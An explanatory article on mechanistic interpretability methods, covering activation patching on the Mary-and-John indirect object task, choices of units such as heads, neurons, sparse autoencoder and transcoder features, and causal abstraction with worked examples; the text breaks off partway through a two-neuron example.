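# Explaining a language model's mechanism: choosing the level of description, the intervention and the place to intervene

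## How a language model's computation can be studied by changing it

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the computations inside such a model produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and examines only its inputs and outputs.

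Much of the field's evidence comes from experiments that change part of a model's computation. A researcher runs the model on some text, overwrites one part of the computation with a different value, lets everything after that part run as usual, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. The overwriting is called an intervention. The researcher has to decide what counts as a part, what value to write, and where in the network to write it, and no theory yet settles any of these decisions.

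### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test animal, has 768 numbers in each such vector. The vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The model then runs through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), and every layer adds its output to the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

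h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the final vector at a position is the starting vector plus everything the layers added there. A researcher can remove or replace one term in this sum and leave the others in place, although the change may alter what later layers add. This is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of work.

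The attention part of a layer consists of attention heads. GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. For each token position, a head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of proportions over that position and the earlier ones. The head averages information from those positions in these proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. Attention heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the MLP's neurons, though some authors use "neuron" for an entry of any vector in the network.

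All the vectors, patterns and neuron values mentioned so far are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. The entries of the matrices are weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same for every input. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights.

### Mary, John and the logit difference

Most of what follows uses one example. The clean input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the natural next word is "Mary". The corrupted input is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the natural next word is "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification, in *Interpretability in the Wild* and traced the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to perform it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists several practical reasons the task has stayed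 in use: the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with.

Studying the behaviour by intervention requires a number that measures how strongly the model favours Mary over John. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 1 to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and only the differences between logits matter. The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of experiment, shows a close variant of the sentence in which the token " Mary" (the space is part of the token) gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07 percent. That probability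 cannot be calculated from the 18.09 alone, because it also depends on the other logits.

The measure m is therefore the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. It is positive when the model favours Mary, and the ratio of Mary's probability to John's is e raised to the power m. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only about 80 percent for the same model, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary.

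The logit difference m is easier to interpret than the probability of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a part that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a contribution of a given size has about the same effect whatever the starting value. It also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a mechanism that only signals that some name should come next. But m can fall either because Mary's logit fell or because John's rose, and an edit that damages the model indiscriminately can change it too. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

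### Correlation between an activation and an answer

Suppose an activation in some layer at the word "drink" is high whenever the answer is Mary and low whenever it is John. This correlation doesn't show that the model uses the activation to choose the name. The input influences both the activation and the answer, which is enough to make them vary together even if no later layer uses the activation.

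Researchers usually find such correlations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The probe itself may even have learned the property from its training examples.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe relies on differ from those that affect the model's answers. They took a probe for the truth of factual statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder (an added network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features) to break the probe's input into features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only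 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Then they subtracted features from the residual stream and counted changed answers. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The gap between the first two groups was smaller when the rankings came from one half of the data and the test from the other half, about 12 percent against 8.5, so the features that ranked high only for the probe did have some effect. Still, finding which of the probe's features mattered most to the model required an intervention, because the probe's weights don't show this.

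### The network as a causal graph

A causal graph consists of nodes, which stand for quantities, and arrows, which run from causes to effects. In most sciences the graph is a guess about the world, but for a neural network it is already known. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the network's list of computing steps is a complete causal graph from input to output. That graph is far too big to understand, so the task is to find a much smaller one that still accounts for the behaviour and whose nodes people can make sense of.

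A node between input and output is called a mediator. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method. In its standard example, a drug gives patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects their health both directly and through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators. Others had edited activations before them (Giulianelli and colleagues altered the hidden states of recurrent networks in 2018), but Vig and colleagues introduced the measures that the field went on to use. They also noted that researchers can run a model on the same sentence repeatedly, with any part set to any value, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

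Call the clean input x and the corrupted input x′. The total effect of changing one into the other is

TE = m(x′) − m(x).

Now pick a part of the network, Z. On the clean input it takes some value z, and on the corrupted input some value z′. The indirect effect through Z is

IE = m(x with Z set to z′) − m(x).

The text stays clean, and only Z is set to the value it would have had on the other sentence. Everything downstream of Z is then recomputed. This procedure is called activation patching, and its other names, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. Comparing results across papers requires checking the sign, because the order of subtraction can differ even within one paper. In Mueller and colleagues' survey, the figure subtracts in the order given here, but the numbered equation uses the opposite order.

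Suppose m is 3.5 on the clean sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one, so that TE = −7. These round numbers are invented but close to the average that Wang and colleagues measured. A researcher overwrites the output of one attention head at the last token with its value from the corrupted run, and m drops from 3.5 to 1.5. Then IE = 1.5 − 3.5 = −2. A negative value means that the head's normal output favoured Mary more than its replacement did.

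Indirect effects need not add up, so this does not mean that the head is responsible for exactly two sevenths of the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that start supplying the correct name only when other heads are disabled. Vig and colleagues studied gender stereotypes, with prompts such as "The nurse said that", for which GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 percent. The ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1, and they reported effects as proportional changes in this ratio, not as differences. On a related set of sentences about pronouns, by contrast, the separate effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads came close to adding up, and changing 10 of the heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

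### Three choices about one sentence

In the example of Mary and John, a researcher who wants to explain the answer "Mary" faces these questions:

- Unit: should the explanation be about whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, directions in the residual stream, or pieces of the weight matrices?
- Intervention: what should replace the unit's normal value? The value from the corrupted sentence is one candidate; zero, an average and random noise are others, and one can also edit the weights.
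- Site: at which layer and at which token should the change go, and in which head or neuron?

It would be convenient to answer them one at a time, but the answers constrain each other.

The choice of unit limits the possible interventions. If the unit is the entire residual stream at one token, replacing it replaces everything that differs there between the two sentences, so one cannot alter a single property alone. With a head, one can change the attention pattern, as Vig and colleagues did, or the output, as Wang and colleagues mostly did. A neuron is a single number that one can set directly. A direction that does not line up with any neuron has to be found first, usually with an extra trained component. All positions share the same weights, so a change to them cannot be confined to the second "John".

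Setting an attention head to zero can mean different things, depending on where the zeroing is done. Each head in an attention layer has its own slice of numbers, and a matrix then mixes the slices. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing heads in GPT-2 small. The naive method zeroes a slice of the output after the mixing, while the corrected method zeroes the head's own slice before it. On a copying task, the effects that the two methods assigned to the 144 heads were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Chance variation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the corrected ranking was almost the same on separate halves of the data. The naive method was probably not removing heads at all, because each slice of the output contains something from every head after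 the mixing.

The intervention affects which sites can look important. In the example, each sentence has 14 tokens, and the two differ only in the tenth, the name of the giver. GPT-2 passes information only forwards, so every activation at the first nine tokens is identical in the two runs, and patching any of them has an indirect effect of exactly zero. Yet the model could hardly answer "Mary" without the second token, her name. If the corrupted sentence were instead "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", activations at that token could show an effect. Of the 2,016 combinations of a head and a token, the original pair can pick out at most the 720 at the last five tokens.

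At two sites, we know the effect of patching in advance. Patching the starting vector of the tenth token turns the clean run into the corrupted run, and patching the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer produces the corrupted run's logits. In both cases the indirect effect equals the total effect, but we learn nothing about the mechanism, so a large effect is not enough to make a site interesting.

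Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted the second mention of the giver in this task either by replacing it with the other name, as in the example, or by adding random noise to its starting vector. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time, which is patching in the reverse direction, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, the name swap detected three of the four heads that Wang and colleagues had found to steer attention away from the repeated name, and noise detected two. Noise detected one of the two heads that register the repetition, and the name swap detected neither. Noise also made a first-layer head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues' evidence indicates that it helps with the task.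 Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text, though they call their evidence tentative. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the set of parts identified as important in GPT-2 small changed as the noise increased.

So a statement like "this head matters for the answer" is incomplete without a description of what was done to the head and what replaced its output. In practice, researchers go back and forth between the three questions. As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse units, such as the residual stream at each layer and token, and moving to heads or neurons once the search has narrowed.

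## Choosing the units of the explanation

An explanation of why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" needs units, which could be layers, attention heads, neurons or patterns spread over many neurons. Mueller and colleagues compare these units by five criteria. An explanation is sparse if it uses little of the network. It is general if it holds for a wide range of inputs, including names and sentence templates that weren't used to find it. It is selective if it accounts for the behaviour in question and little else, so disabling its units would disrupt the choice between Mary and John but not the model's grammar. It is faithful if it matches what the original network does. The last criterion, human understandability, is the hardest to measure, and it is unclear whether anyone can yet measure it reliably.

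No unit does best on all five criteria. Treating the whole network as a single unit is perfectly faithful and general, but explains nothing. Finer units tend to be sparser and more selective, but there are more of them to search, and those that a researcher has to train separately may not match what the network does. Researchers also check some criteria far more often than others. They commonly measure faithfulness when they study circuits, which are sets of units and connections thought to carry out a behaviour. Few studies test generality, because that requires a new and carefully built set of inputs. Researchers usually don't measure selectivity, because they assume without testing that a small, faithful circuit must also be selective.

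How much each criterion matters depends on the aim. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour needs all five. Someone who already has a hypothesis, for example that the model stores which name occurred twice, can use units that are uninterpretable on their own, since the hypothesis supplies their meaning. The faithfulness requirement is then stricter, because changing the unit must change the answer in the way the hypothesis predicts. For editing a model, the most important criteria are that the edit works on new inputs and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Sparsity still matters, because retraining every weight might achieve the same edit but with a greater risk of side effects.

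### Layers, heads and neurons

Layers, heads and neurons are parts of the network itself. Nobody has to train anything to find them, and their number is finite.

The coarsest unit is the output of a whole layer, or of its attention part or MLP. There are so few of these that even a slow method can test every one. But swapping a whole layer's output can change information about names, grammar and topic at once. Experiments on layers can therefore show where some information is available, but not how the model encodes it or how to change it without changing other things.

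GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads are a natural choice of unit for a task like the one with Mary and John, where the answer has to come from elsewhere in the sentence. Each head outputs a vector of 64 numbers, which can carry several kinds of information at once. Mueller and colleagues consider nearly all heads polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a head's outputs alone rarely show what it does.

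Neurons are much finer units, and there are far more of them. GPT-2 small has 3,072 in each MLP, or 36,864 in all. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 239,616 MLP neurons, compared with 234 heads and MLPs. Testing neurons one at a time requires a run of the model for each, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. Testing every combination is infeasible because the number of combinations doubles with each neuron added, and 20 neurons already have more than a million.

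Many neurons are polysemantic too, so a neuron is not an ideal unit even though its value is a single number. Mueller and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. If such a neuron is active in the sentence about Mary, we can't tell from its value which of these it is responding to, and setting it to zero would disturb all of them.

### Superposition

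The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. According to this hypothesis, a network can learn more concepts than it has neurons by encoding them in overlapping parts of its activation space (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*). Each concept has a direction in that space, which need not line up with any neuron.

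A toy case with two neurons shows how this can work. Suppose the network has to keep track of three properties of a text: whether it mentions an animal, whether it is in French, and whether it contains a digit. It could use three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

animal = (1, 0), French = (−0.5, 0.87), digit = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the text mentions an animal and has neither of the other properties, the two neurons take the values (1, 0). A later layer can check for a property by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry of that property's direction and adding the products. The sum is 1 for the animal property and −0.5 for each of the other two. If the later layer treats negative sums as "absent", it gets all three properties right from the values of only two neurons.

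Errors arise when properties occur together. For a French text about an animal, the neurons take the values (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for "animal" and "French" each return 0.5 instead of 1. A network gains from this arrangement only if properties rarely occur together, so the hypothesis assumes that any given text involves few of the concepts a model represents. With hundreds of neurons instead of two, far more directions can be nearly at right angles to each other and so hardly interfere.

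In the example, the first neuron has the value 1 for animals and −0.5 for both French and digits, so it responds to three unrelated properties. These properties are still quite distinct along directions that mix the two neurons.

### Subspaces, directions and non-linear features

If concepts lie along such directions, a direction is the right unit. To measure how strongly an activation vector points in a direction, a researcher multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights are not part of the network, and there are infinitely many possible directions, so nobody can test them all. With labelled examples, a researcher can use the direction a probe has learned, or subtract the average activation on texts without a property from the average on texts with it. Several directions together make up a subspace, which can hold a variable with many possible values. Finding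 the right subspace usually requires a hypothesis about the algorithm and matched pairs of inputs to train on.

All of these directions come from an additional fitting step, so they can reflect the examples or random initialization used in that step as well as the model. For example, the probe for true statements described earlier relied on many features that had little effect on the model's answers.

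Some properties may not be represented by a single direction. Mueller and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and by Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found features encoded in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction. A method that assigns each day its own direction can detect Sunday but misses the circle, which puts Sunday next to Monday. Researchers have no systematic way to find such non-linear features, and most interventions assume that features are linear.

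Researchers keep proposing new units of explanation. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed representations that can be expressed in words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from cognitive science, where it means a shared store that many separate processes can draw on.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels or a hypothesis. Researchers train it on a large number of activation vectors x from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 8. It first computes a much longer list of numbers f and then tries to rebuild x from it:

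f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of f are the activations of the SAE's features, which many papers call latents, and each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction belonging to one feature. The rebuilt vector x̂ is thus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise

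L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of all feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active, so newer designs often omit it. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs set a feature's activation to zero when it is below a threshold learned for that feature.

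Researchers find out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active, or by having a language model describe those texts. But neither this step nor the formula takes into account the model's prediction of the next word, so an SAE can have features for details that the model never uses and lack one for a concept that matters. As with a probe, only an intervention can show whether a feature affects the answer.

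The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, so replacing x with it in the running model would change the output before the researcher had intervened on anything. Researchers usually add an error term, e = x − x̂, back to the reconstruction, which restores x exactly. The model then behaves as before, but some of the information passes through e, a vector that nobody can interpret.

The number of features is also a problem. Patching a feature can have an effect only if its activation differs between the clean and corrupted inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that this still leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example in Gemma-2-2B. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls intervention-based search over SAE features computationally impractical for this reason.

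### Transcoders and the attribution graph

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder is a similar network, trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature detects one direction in the residual stream and adds another, and a researcher can replace the MLP with the transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, built on this in *Circuit Tracing*. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these for the MLPs gives a replacement model. It imitates the original only roughly, and its errors build up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, they therefore make a local version in two steps. They hold the attention patterns and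 the rescaling factors at the values these had in the original run. Then, at each layer and token, they add an error term,

error = original MLP output − transcoder output.

The local replacement model now reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. Because the attention patterns are fixed, everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features.

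The attribution graph is a drawing of these sums. Its nodes are the starting vectors of the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The arrow from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

(activation of s) × (effect of one unit of s on the input of t).

For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature promoting the word "Austin" might get a total input of 5. The graph might show 3 coming from a feature for Texas, 1.5 from a feature for capital cities and 0.5 from an error term (the numbers are invented). A full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes that contribute little to the output.

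Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so in the example the graph shows that something outside the features supplied a tenth of the input, but not what that was or where it came from. The exact match with the original model isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because a bad one would match just as exactly, with larger error terms. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show that a head carried information from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why it attended to "Mary" and not "John", which is the central question in that task. Ameisen and colleagues test what the graph suggests by intervening in the original model.

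### Whether larger autoencoders converge on natural units

Early work on SAEs raised the hope that a large enough one would find the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller parts). They used eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

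To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, they added features to it from a larger one. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs activations better, the new feature added information it lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. There were too many combinations to try, so they sorted the larger SAE's features by their cosine similarity to the closest match in the smaller SAE. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.

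Of the 1,536 features in the larger of the two smallest SAEs, 657 (43 percent) had no close match in the smaller one. (Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give the share as about a third.) One unmatched feature responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger SAE. Adding all the unmatched features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 percent, closing roughly half the gap between the two. Chance differences between training runs explain little of this mismatch, since SAEs of equal size had close matches for 94 percent of their features.

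The features of large SAEs can themselves be split into parts. This is stronger evidence against natural units than the gaps in an SAE with 768 features, which are expected at that size. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four parts on average. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options in 73 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on the model.

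The sparsity penalty may cause this. Suppose the model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs a blue square from two activations of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single feature for blue squares reconstructs the same vector from one activation of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the SAE has enough spare features, training will favour the combined feature even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

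The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something that none of its parts contain. The experiments also cover only two small models. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

### Neurons compared with learned features

For several years the evidence seemed to favour learned features over neurons. Marks and colleagues found that circuits of SAE features reach higher faithfulness with fewer units than circuits of neurons, a finding Mueller and colleagues repeat in their survey. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the difference to how earlier work had tested neurons.

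Researchers had Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases like "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-ranked units, set all others to their average values, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Using the neurons inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each inner neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons, while nothing in the architecture favors individual entries of the output vector. A better method of estimating effects then made the circuits about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. With this method, about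 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the logit difference, and setting only those neurons to their average values removed nearly all of it.

Choosing between "is" and "are" is an easy case, so Arora and colleagues also studied the question about Dallas, which Anthropic researchers had earlier traced with cross-layer transcoders. They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that the earlier study had found in another model. For five of the six groups, scaling the neurons up or down changed the model's top answer as expected. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that some neurons have readable roles, but the roles of more than 200 others in the circuit remain unidentified, and the researchers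 chose the scaling factor separately for each group.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what transcoders add to a model's existing neurons. In 13 public transcoders, they found many features whose input and output directions both nearly match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion weights, these near-copies made up 6 to 37 percent of the features but 58 to 83 percent of feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

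The other features look less dependable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random starts, only about 22,000 features appeared in both runs, and nearly half of those were near-copies of neurons. They also compared how the outputs of the original MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The near-copies alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. Because this test covers only small changes, the other features may still behave correctly under larger interventions.

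Transcoders still did better in several tests. They rebuilt the MLP's output more accurately, although neurons with a small trained correction better preserved the model's next-word probabilities. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 76 percent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When a model translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, while the transcoder had a clean feature for the colour that combined two to four neurons. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its full range of activations was harder to interpret. Superposition therefore seems to be real, but less of an obstacle inside MLPs than many researchers had assumed. The residual stream has no neurons, so fine-grained units there have to be learned.

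### Matching units to aims

Mueller and colleagues recommend SAE features for explaining a behaviour without a hypothesis, subspaces for testing a hypothesis, and heads, neurons or layers for editing. The results of Arora and colleagues and of Shabalin and Piotrowski are a reason to start with neurons instead of SAE features when there is no hypothesis, since neurons need no extra training and leave no error term. For steering, Mueller and colleagues cite a comparison in which directions computed from labelled examples worked much better than SAE features.

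| Aim | Unit to start with | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow down where a behaviour arises | Residual stream or whole blocks, by layer and token | Few to test | Shows where information is, not how the model encodes it |
| Trace how information moves between words | Attention heads | No other part moves information between positions | One head can carry several kinds of information |
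| Explain a behaviour without a hypothesis | Neurons inside the MLPs | Belong to the model and give small circuits in the tasks tested | Hundreds to interpret, and weak activations mix meanings |
| Look for specific or unexpected concepts | SAE or transcoder features | Can isolate concepts that no single neuron does | Depend on size and random start, and leave an error term |
| Test a hypothesis about a variable | Learned subspace | Can hold a variable spread over many neurons | The fitting step may create the match it reports |
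| Steer or edit the model | Layers, heads or a direction from labelled examples | Need not be readable | May change other behaviour as well |

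## Stating the explanation as an algorithm and testing it

Suppose a researcher has found every head and neuron that GPT-2 small needs to answer "Mary". The list shows which parts matter, but not what they compute. The model might find the name that occurs only once and carry it to the end of the sentence. Or it might use the order of the names, answering with the first name for Mary, John, John and the second for Mary, John, Mary. Both procedures give the right answer on every sentence of this kind.

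In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe such a system. The computational level is the function the system computes, here completing the sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithmic level consists of the steps and intermediate quantities that lead from input to output, and the implementation level is the machinery that carries out the steps. Researchers can observe a language model's function from outside, and they know its machinery completely because they can read every weight, but they don't know its algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the position of cognitive scientists, who can study behaviour or brain chemistry and want to know about the processes in between. It also warns against "just-so" stories, algorithms that sound plausible but have no connection to the model's internals.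 Ruling these out requires an exact condition for when an algorithm describes a network.

### Causal abstraction

The researcher first writes the proposed algorithm as a high-level model, a small causal graph with named variables and a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. In the second procedure for Mary and John, the only intermediate variable is the order of the names, which has two possible values and determines which name the procedure outputs. The researcher then matches each variable to a site in the network and defines a translation, τ, from the values at that site to the variable's values.

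Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as follows. For every input x and every intervention that sets a site I to a value i,

τ(L with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I) set to τ(i), run on τ(x).

L is the low-level model, the network, and H is the high-level model, the algorithm. On the left, the researcher changes the site, runs the rest of the network, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, the researcher first translates the input and the change, then makes the translated change in the algorithm and runs the rest of it. If the two results always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that matching of variables to sites.

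This requires much more than matching the network's answers on ordinary inputs. Both procedures for Mary and John pass that test, but at most one of them may still agree with the network when someone changes its intermediate values.

Researchers can't try every intervention, because a site can take infinitely many values, most of which never occur on any text. Instead, they use interchange interventions. In the network, they use activation patching to copy activations from a second input, called the source, into a run on a base input. They also make the same swap in the high-level model to predict what the network should output.

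### Adding three numbers

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, without error. One hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b and then adds c, and a rival hypothesis is that it first computes b + c and then adds a.

Suppose the base input is [1, 3, 5] and the source input is [4, 5, 6]. Without intervention, the network outputs 9 for the base and 15 for the source. We then copy one site's value from the source run into the base run. If the site holds a + b, its value becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the base's third number to get 9 + 5 = 14. If the site holds b + c, its value becomes 5 + 6 = 11, and the network adds the base's first number to get 1 + 11 = 12. An output of 9 would suggest that the network doesn't use the site for this input, and an output of 15 would suggest that the site carries everything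 the answer depends on.

The result 12 does not by itself show that the site holds b + c, because a site that holds only the first number, a, would also give 12 (4 + 3 + 5). The source [4, 3, 5] distinguishes the two possibilities because it differs from the base only in the first number. With this source, a site that holds a gives 12 again, while a site that holds b + c gives 9.

The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal. Here are the predictions of the two original hypotheses for five sources, always with [1, 3, 5] as the base:

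| Source | Output if the site holds a + b | Output if the site holds b + c |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5, 6] | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| [6, 2, 1] | 8 + 5 = 13 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| [3, 5, 7] | 8 + 5 = 13 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| [2, 0, 6] | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| [1, 8, 5] | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 13 = 14 |

The two hypotheses predict the same result in each of the last three rows, so the network's behavior there cannot favor one over the other. Their predictions match whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount between base and source.

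The usual score for such tests is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs for which the network and the high-level model give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs tested).

Suppose the site holds b + c, but a researcher tests the hypothesis that it holds a + b. The network's output matches the prediction on three of the five pairs in the table, so the false hypothesis gets an IIA of 60 percent. Its IIA is zero on the two pairs where the hypotheses predict different outputs. With random digits from 0 to 9, the two hypotheses would predict the same output on only about 7 percent of pairs, because sums take many values. Accidental agreement is much more common in tasks with only two possible answers.

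The sentences about Mary and John are such a task, and their standard pair cannot separate the two procedures described above. The source is the corrupted sentence, in which Mary is the giver, so the swap makes the model answer "John" whether the site holds the name to be output or the order of the names. In the second case, the later layers pick the second name, which is also John. A source with other names would separate the procedures, for instance "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". After this swap, the model would answer "Tom" if the site holds the name and "John" if it holds the order.

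Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out a related limit of IIA, which depends only on the high-level model's output after the swap and not on how the model arrived at it. Two algorithms that give the same outputs on all the tested swaps therefore get the same score, however different their other steps are.

### Finding a variable that no neuron holds

In the addition example, the sum sat at a site that the researcher could simply copy. Usually a variable is spread over many entries of an activation vector that also holds other information. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has just two neurons. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it should output "true" only if both are true. The neurons compute

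h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

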